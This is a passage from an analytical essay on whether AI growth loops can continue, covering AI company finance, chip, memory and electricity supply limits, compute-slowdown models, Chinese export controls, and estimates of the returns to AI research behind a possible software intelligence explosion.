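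AI developers and their suppliers depend on each other. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and sell it compute. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capital spending partly on capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to use. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $441 billion, while *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts them at $518 billion. Either sum is about seven or eight times the company's annualised revenue in July. If Anthropic's growth stopped, its suppliers would lose sales and have to honour guarantees just as lenders were becoming more cautious. Supplier finance therefore weakens this brake while revenue is growing, but could make it much stronger if growth stops.

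### How much growth the spending assumes

Wachter and Wachter, writing for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, warn that the five big spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their investment. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much productivity would have to rise to justify the spending.

The calculation starts from 2022, when the five companies invested $155 billion. If that sum just replaced the quarter of their equipment that wears out each year, the equipment was worth $620 billion. To multiply this stock by some number m, the companies would build it up in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three, at a total cost of $620 billion × (1.75m − 0.75). Actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion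 to productivity, so the companies are investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold.

This is an estimate of what managers believe, and they might be wrong. According to the paper, they could be caught up in a bubble, or in a race where each company builds for a share of the market that they can't all win. If the true gain is smaller than they expect, the investments lose money and some borrowers may miss interest payments.

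The model then allows for up to two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so it isn't a forecast.

| Further jumps | Probability | Yearly AI investment after 2030 | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion | 5% |
| One | 50% | $1,186 billion | 20% |
| Two | 25% | $3,192 billion | 58% |

The first row matters most for the money loop. In that scenario, the companies were right about the 2.7-fold gain, but yearly investment still ends up about 60% below the paper's 2027 estimate of $1,090 billion. Once the companies own the equipment they want, they only have to replace it. Investment would stay at or above the 2027 level only if productivity jumped again.

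### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed at the time. Many borrowed to do it, some from the companies that sold them the equipment. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in 2002. Internet traffic kept growing throughout. The builders were right that people would want the capacity, but the revenue came too late to pay their debts.

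AI spending is already larger relative to the economy. Wachter and Wachter put telecoms investment at about 1.5% of American GDP at its peak, and AI investment at 1.2% in 2025, 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. (The AI figures overstate the gap somewhat, because they divide the companies' worldwide spending by American GDP.)

The comparison with the fibre boom is imperfect. Most fibre lay unused after the boom, whereas Axios reported in April 2026 that the AI industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. The largest AI spenders also have other profitable businesses, which WorldCom lacked. But fibre lasts for decades, while Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts about four years. A glut of chips would therefore clear sooner than the glut of fibre did, but AI companies have less time to earn back what they spend, and a lender who seized a data centre full of four-year-old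 chips would recover much less.

### The size of the economy

Even with willing lenders and eager customers, AI revenue cannot triple every year for long. According to You and Bye, tripling each year, or growing about tenfold every two years, would take the two companies' revenue from $100 billion to the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this a very naive extrapolation, and revenue is not quite the same as GDP, but it does show that within six years either growth slows or AI transforms the economy.

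Capital spending would hit a limit sooner. If it started at 2.4% of American GDP in 2026 and grew by 70% a year while the economy grew by 3%, it would reach about 18% of GDP in 2030, roughly the share that all private investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets takes today. AI would have to displace nearly all other private investment, attract a great deal of foreign money, or make the economy much larger.

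If AI raises economic output, the ceiling on its revenue rises too. But even the most extreme of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios adds 58% to GDP by 2030, while six years of tripling multiplies revenue by 729. The economy's size therefore hardly constrains revenue growth at the present rate in 2027, but constrains it strongly in the 2030s. AI revenue could grow perhaps a hundredfold before reaching the ceiling, which would pay for a lot of compute.

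### Missing a target and still paying the bill

OpenAI may still be able to equip its next data centres despite its flat revenue. Forlini reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that, it could continue at that pace for nearly three years without selling more shares. A company with enough cash can miss its sales target by 20% and still pay for every chip it has ordered.

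This is a good reason to doubt that one bad quarter would stop the loop, but a weaker reason to expect the loop to continue for several years, because each order must be larger than the last. If OpenAI's cash burn doubled every year, starting with $90 billion in 2027, the $130 billion would run out in early 2028. Slow revenue would first reduce the company's new orders, and would leave it with less compute only a year or two later.

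Suppliers may feel the effect earlier. On the Friday when the news about OpenAI's revenue reached the market, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the previous day had also unsettled investors. A lower share price makes it harder for a supplier to raise money for its next building, even if OpenAI pays every bill on time.

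### Figures that would show the brakes to be weak

| Brake | Latest figure | Evidence that the brake is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Each step in ability costs a multiple of the last | Revenue rose by roughly 15% per index point in early 2026 | Revenue rises by 17% or more per point for several years |
| Prices fall | The cost of a given score falls about 13-fold a year | Use of models at a fixed score rises more than 13-fold a year |
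| Competitors catch up | Open models on home computers trail by a year or less | Revenue from year-old models holds steady |
| Lenders lose confidence | 8.5% on Anthropic's unguaranteed debt, against 5.75% with a guarantee | The gap narrows while unguaranteed lending grows |
| The economy is only so large | $105 billion of combined revenue in August 2026 | Revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and still triples each year beyond $1 trillion |

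Outsiders can already follow some of these figures. Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts, and the interest rates on large loans usually become known. A narrower gap in interest rates would be most informative if lenders were also offering more money without guarantees, since the gap can shrink because only the safest borrowers are still applying. Usage figures are the hardest to get. AI companies sometimes announce how much text their models process, but the total mixes cheap answers with expensive ones. Testing the price brake would require companies to report usage separately for each level of ability and keep the levels fixed from year to year.

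## Can chips, electricity and data centres be supplied fast enough?

Turning revenue and loans into compute requires making chips, building data centres to house them and connecting those data centres to a power supply. So far this has happened quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year.

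In a newer, lower estimate from Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and that surge probably accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates. Over three years, capacity would grow 36-fold at the older rate and 16-fold at the newer one. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, began shipping its next generation of chips.

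### Chips, packaging and memory

Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years, partly because the machines, most of them from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new factory takes four to five years. AI companies have avoided much of this wait by taking over existing production lines. A commenter on Nesov's online essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. If that use grew by 65% a year, as the commenter assumes, AI would fill all of those lines in four and a half to six years, and further growth would depend on new factories.

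Nesov estimates that sellers' profit makes up as much as about 60% of the cost of a complete training system. A margin that large suggests chips are scarce, though weak competition could also explain it. The margin also gives sellers room to cut prices if demand slows.

After making a processor, manufacturers mount it together with its memory, a step called packaging. A shortage of packaging capacity limited the supply of high-end chips in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) still listed it as a limit in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Packaging lines are usually quicker to build than chip factories. TSMC and its customers mostly keep packaging prices private, so outsiders notice a shortage mainly through late deliveries.

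The supply of memory became a tight limit on AI in late 2025. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. A leading AI system had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI*. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to build. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* predicted that the shortage would last until at least the end of 2027. If memory prices fall before then while shipments of AI chips keep growing, memory is a weaker limit on AI than it now appears.

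### Electricity

In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). In April, the IEA had projected a similar 950 terawatt-hours, with consumption at AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030.

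Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% that the IEA recorded for these data centres in 2025. If each unit of electricity also powered 40% more computing every year, total computing would grow about 1.7-fold a year, far short of the recent 2.5-fold. To match that pace with the projected electricity, computing per unit of electricity would have to double every year. So unless chips become more efficient very quickly, either the IEA's projection is too low or growth in computing will slow considerably before 2030.

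Much of the delay comes from equipment and paperwork:

| What a data centre needs | Usual wait | Sign of scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2–3 years | Rising prices |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Orders rose 70% in 2025 |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places | More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects in queues worldwide |

The queue figure, from the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. Turbines arrive slowly because only a few foundries can make the heat-resistant blades and coatings, according to Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency*. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November outlook, says fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak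 demand.

The wait for electricity slows AI companies far more than its price does. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $40–50 billion for one gigawatt. Even spread over ten years, that is $4–5 billion a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity to run the site at full power costs about $0.7 billion a year, so doubling the electricity price would raise the combined annual cost by only about 13%. A company in this position will gladly pay more for power that arrives sooner, so its electricity bill is a poor measure of how much the wait slows it down.

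### Why shortages matter less over ten years

If turbine factories are already full, higher prices can't increase output next month. Over one or two years, buyers mostly compete for a fixed supply, so shortages greatly slow the feedback loops. Shortages slow them less over ten years, because suppliers can build several rounds of factories and buyers can find substitutes.

*Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), counts 47 gigawatts of gas plants planned on the sites of American data centres, which would let their owners avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts. The IEA also calculates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 of the 2,500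 gigawatts of projects waiting for grid connections to go ahead.

These substitutes also have limits. By April 2026 only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. A site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. It also needs turbines, which are already in short supply. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15–27 gigawatts by 2030. Manufacturers have also been reluctant to add capacity. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, predicts that they will expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Their caution is reasonable, since a factory that opens after a boom may never earn back its cost, but it prolongs the shortage.

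The IEA thinks that bottlenecks make very fast growth less likely in the next few years but that electricity demand could exceed its central projection after 2030. This supports the view that shortages will slow AI less as time passes. But a decade is long enough for supply to catch up only if demand doesn't grow too fast. If compute grew 2.5-fold every year for ten years, it would multiply about 9,500 times. With 40% more computing per unit of electricity every year, AI would then need about 330 times as much electricity as today. All data centres now use about 1.5% of the world's electricity. If AI accounts for even a fifth of that, it would need roughly as much as the whole world uses now. Shortages are therefore a strong obstacle to compute growing at the present rate until 2036, though they would do little to stop it from reaching a level that seems huge today.

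### Bigger projects take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow without hitting any hard limit. Each increase in scale forces a company into a slower kind of project:

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
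| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time. Suppose investors want to see what one step earns before paying for the next, and the first tenfold step takes one year, the second two and the third three. Compute then grows tenfold in the first year, 3.2-fold a year during the second step and 2.2-fold a year during the third. Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

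The assumption that investors will be cautious has not held up well so far. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, and Anthropic has committed to spend several times its annual revenue. If companies order without waiting for results, longer lead times still slow them down, but by less. A company whose orders grow 2.2-fold a year needs 2.9 years to order ten times as much. If the larger order also takes a year longer to arrive, the company's compute grows tenfold in 3.9 years, or about 1.8-fold a year.

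Construction can also be much faster than usual. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI says one to two years is typical. Since Colossus opened in 2024, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost $35 billion by Epoch AI's figures. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling at this rate until sites cost several hundred billion dollars, longer lead times do little to slow growth. If lenders start to demand results before each new order, the stronger version of the argument would apply again.

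### What slower compute growth would do to ability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how much AI progress depends on compute. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, and their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the compute that trains a model, A is how far better methods multiply its effect, and E is the compute for research experiments. A larger λ means that more experiments speed up research more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. In this model, compute helps twice, by training larger models and by paying for experiments that improve methods. If time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, and training and experiments keep constant shares of compute, it follows that:

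growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45 and cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, whatever the exact value of the multiplier.

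As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose methods stayed the same. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, though it flattened somewhat at the top. The test was small, with only two families, and the researchers do not treat the result as decisive.

They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, they would reach it seven years later than the earlier trend implied. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

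Those dates already look too late. They are based on a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but METR (2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is about tenfold growth a year, instead of 3.3-fold. OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, so by the model's rule it should recently have grown about tenfold a year too. Tripling the compute budget each year while chips give about 40% more computing per dollar produces only about fourfold growth. OpenAI may have shifted compute from customers to research, and METR has changed its tasks, but better methods or AI's own work on research probably also contributed to the faster doubling.

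The model deliberately leaves out research done by AI. It assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which better methods alone drive a self-sustaining acceleration. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. If AI systems doing research could make up for missing compute, the delays could be much shorter.

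Nesov considers a sharper slowdown. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year, largely because companies spent more on each one. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks companies probably can't afford unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as chips improve in value for money, about 1.4-fold a year. The 2,000-fold increase that Nesov expects between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double about every 26 months, and one that had doubled every 3.6 months would double about every 14.

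Commenters on the essay expect a milder slowdown. One thinks growing chip production and better hardware would keep growth at about 1.56-fold a year, because sellers would have to accept lower profits. Nesov replies that eliminating those profits entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter expects progress in AI abilities to slow noticeably only two or three years after compute does, since laboratories would still be learning to use the chips they had.

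Growth in training compute could slow even if chips are plentiful. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, partly because training runs have become longer. Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers, said in a podcast that companies have little reason to lengthen runs further, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. They expected compute to grow 2.5-fold to threefold a year if runs stopped getting longer.

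### Chinese laboratories with fewer chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which provides a rough natural experiment in AI research with less compute. At first sight, the results suggest that compute matters little. Nesov estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4 in 2022. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took on the order of 10²⁴, and the model did better on most benchmarks.

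But methods improved everywhere in those two years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 in 2024 would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, close to what DeepSeek used. DeepSeek showed that a good laboratory can reach a two-year-old standard with relatively little compute, which is much easier than setting a new one. The best American models trained in 2024 may have used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

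The controls also had a large gap. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, so export figures understated their computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed. Such a slowdown would be strong evidence that compute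 limits progress, but so far it is only a company's expectation about a rule a few weeks old.

Chinese laboratories may have narrowed the gap with American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing it on an industrial scale. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The more the Chinese laboratories relied on distillation, the less their progress shows about how a leading laboratory would cope with scarce chips.

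The two effects should look different. A laboratory that loses chips will probably train fewer or smaller models and have trouble serving its customers. One that loses access to stronger models' outputs could keep releasing models on time, but each would improve less, especially in skills that earlier models learned from those outputs. Since the United States is restricting both at once, a general slowdown in China would not show which restriction caused it. It would be more useful to compare Chinese companies that rented chips abroad with those that train mainly on chips at home. Both groups would lose the chance to copy, but the new rule would reduce only the first group's compute. If the companies that rented abroad slowed down much more, a shortage of chips would be the likely reason.

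## Do AI improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

Even if the supply of chips stopped growing, AI could still improve through better methods. If AI found those methods itself, the research loop could run on software alone. I. J. Good wrote in a 1965 paper that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, a passage quoted in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025).

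Each generation of AI could build a better one, as Good expected, without causing an explosion, because each also faces a harder problem than the last. Eth and Davidson show this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if this pattern continued, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

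### Jones's equation

Economists usually describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
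- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles.

Whitfill and colleagues' model of compute slowdowns has the same form, with compute for experiments in place of researchers.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes this substitution. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI workers the chips can run, so L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

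growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate increases as A rises. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r, so the condition for a software intelligence explosion is r > 1. r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

In the table, the first doubling takes six months and λ is 1. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 2.4 times as much work as the last, but there are twice as many AI workers to do it, so it takes 19% longer.

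| | r = 0.8 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work compared with the previous doubling | 2.38 times | 2 times | 1.78 times |
| Second doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 28.5 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Time for 5 doublings | 3.6 years | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Time for 10 doublings | 12.3 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |
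| Time for 20 doublings | 82 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |

The three cases diverge slowly at first but end up very far apart. A smaller λ makes them diverge more slowly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that doubling AI research labour raises the pace of progress by only about 23%. On that assumption, at r = 1.2 each doubling is about 3% shorter than the last, and the tenth still takes 73% as long as the first.

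Progress could also be fast before it fizzles. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7, but automation has already cut the time for the first doubling of AI software to one month. The software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year before slowing down.

### How the chip industry paid for Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much harder improvements had become to find in many fields by dividing each field's growth rate by its number of researchers. Moore's law is their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but by the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth per researcher fell by 6.8% a year, or by half every ten years, and the industry made up for it by hiring more researchers.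 If it had kept its original number, growth would have slowed to about 9% a year after four decades, according to Jones's equation (with λ at 1).

Growth per researcher fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and about 10% a year for the average company. Across the US economy, growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41 after the 1930s, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth did not speed up.

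This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below one. Transistor density grew about five times as fast as the number of researchers, which makes r about 5 for chips. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 5 to 7 for computing power per dollar. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find both in chips and in the economy as a whole. Despite their high r, chips did not start a runaway feedback loop, because a denser chip could not replace the engineers who designed it.

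The number of researchers may also be a poor measure of the research that mattered. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed the US-wide data and could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two rose together so smoothly that 67 years of data were only as useful as about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Even so, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate that followed, Clancy found considerable consensus about what the data show.

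### Estimates of r for AI

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for a long time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07.

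This shortcut can be badly wrong when growth has not been steady. Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers test every proposed change. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted Jones's equation to the whole history, including a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, they got an r of 0.83. In the fitted equation, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and doubling efficiency slows it by 28%. If both double, progress slows by about 6%, so the loop would narrowly fail to sustain itself.

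For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of published authors, so they combined a single data point with broad starting assumptions. The table also includes two estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), as Tadepalli reports them.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
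| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
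| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges are 90% or 95% statistical intervals, but those from Eth and Davidson and from Forethought are based largely on judgement. Nearly all the central estimates are above one, and most of the ranges include one. Several of the estimates rely on the same data about computer vision, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, which has the best data and the lowest estimate. Chess is a narrow problem, though, and a language model may have many more parts left to improve than a chess engine does.

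### Why the estimates disagree

Nobody knows exactly whose work to count as research effort. Tadepalli counts the staff of leading laboratories, whose numbers have grown very quickly from a small base. But those laboratories also use ideas from universities and other branches of AI. If the relevant research community grew by only 30% a year, the same efficiency figures would give an r of about 3.5 instead of 1.07. Progress may also be driving the growth in researchers, since a field that is making easy progress attracts more people.

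The estimates of efficiency growth differ even more. Tadepalli combines four of them:

| Evidence | Efficiency growth per year (log scale) | r if divided by staff growth |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| Compute needed to pretrain language models | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Retraining old designs, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.1 |

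The last figure is so low because some methods save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs. Measured efficiency therefore rises as companies train bigger models, even without new inventions. The first three estimates may include these gains, which a lab with a fixed number of chips could not rely on.

Other gains may come from better data. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. Dividing by the growth in laboratory staff would put r between 0.8 and 4.5. But tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that. Companies have meanwhile spent billions of dollars on cleaner text, expert-written examples and practice problems. Distillation, which trains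 a small model to imitate a larger one, also saves a lot of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

A count of researchers leaves out spending on data and the teacher's compute, so it makes r look too high. But AI already produces some of its own training material, so part of the gain from better data could come from the loop itself.

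Even with perfect data on training, researchers would need to convert it into the right units. The r > 1 condition applies to the amount of research that AI can do on fixed chips, while the computer-vision studies measure the cost of training. Forethought gets from one to the other through a series of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
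| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever-larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Some of the remaining gains are used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out. In the first adjustment, Forethought doubles r, a compromise between small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would put the final r at about 1.0. The estimate is a reasonable summary of what one might believe, but it is weak evidence that r is above or below 1.

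### How far efficiency could rise

Even if r starts above one, it must eventually fall, because software can only become so efficient. No program could make a pocket calculator do expert-level research, for example. Forethought estimates that training the first AI able to do all AI research would be between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times less efficient than the best possible software would allow.

Part of that gap is how much more efficiently people learn than AI does. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and assumes that training such an AI would take about 10²⁸, so matching human learning would be a 10,000-fold gain, give or take a factor of 100. The rest is room to learn more efficiently than people, who live too briefly to see much data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time on things unrelated to AI research. Forethought allows a further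 factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for this, which it says involves a fair amount of guesswork. The largest measured gain it cites is far smaller, about 100-fold in three years for models at the level of GPT-2.

In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with every tenfold gain in efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10¹¹ times above the starting point and r starts at 1.2, r drops to one after a gain of only about 70-fold. Progress slows from then on, even though the ceiling is still more than a billion times higher. If r starts at 2.4, progress keeps speeding up until efficiency has risen about 2.6 million-fold. So even a distant ceiling can slow progress quite early if r declines this steadily, though nobody has measured whether it does.

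Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. The chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent overall pace, with about half the progress coming from software and half from compute. The simulated progress comes from software alone.

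The three-year result depends less on r than one might expect, because Forethought assumes that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At eight times the old speed, software alone would deliver about four years of overall progress in a year even if r were exactly one. Ten years of progress in one would be much harder to reach at that speed-up, and would require r to stay high and the ceiling to be far away. The size of the initial speed-up is also uncertain. Five AI researchers surveyed on how much automation would speed up overall progress gave answers ranging from 2 to 20 times.

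These simulations assume a sudden switch to full automation. But weaker AI systems would probably have found many of the easy improvements first, leaving fewer for the system that automates everything. Forethought also ran a version with gradual automation and reached much the same conclusions, though it has little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Picking the easy apples first

Jones's equation adds up all research effort into one number, which has odd implications. Tadepalli points out that, under the equation, enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation also implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could make any discovery.

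Cunningham and Shetty (2026) drop this assumption. In their model, as Tadepalli describes it, AI research is like picking apples, and AI can only reach apples up to a certain height. AI labour is abundant, so the limit is AI's reach, not the number of pickers.

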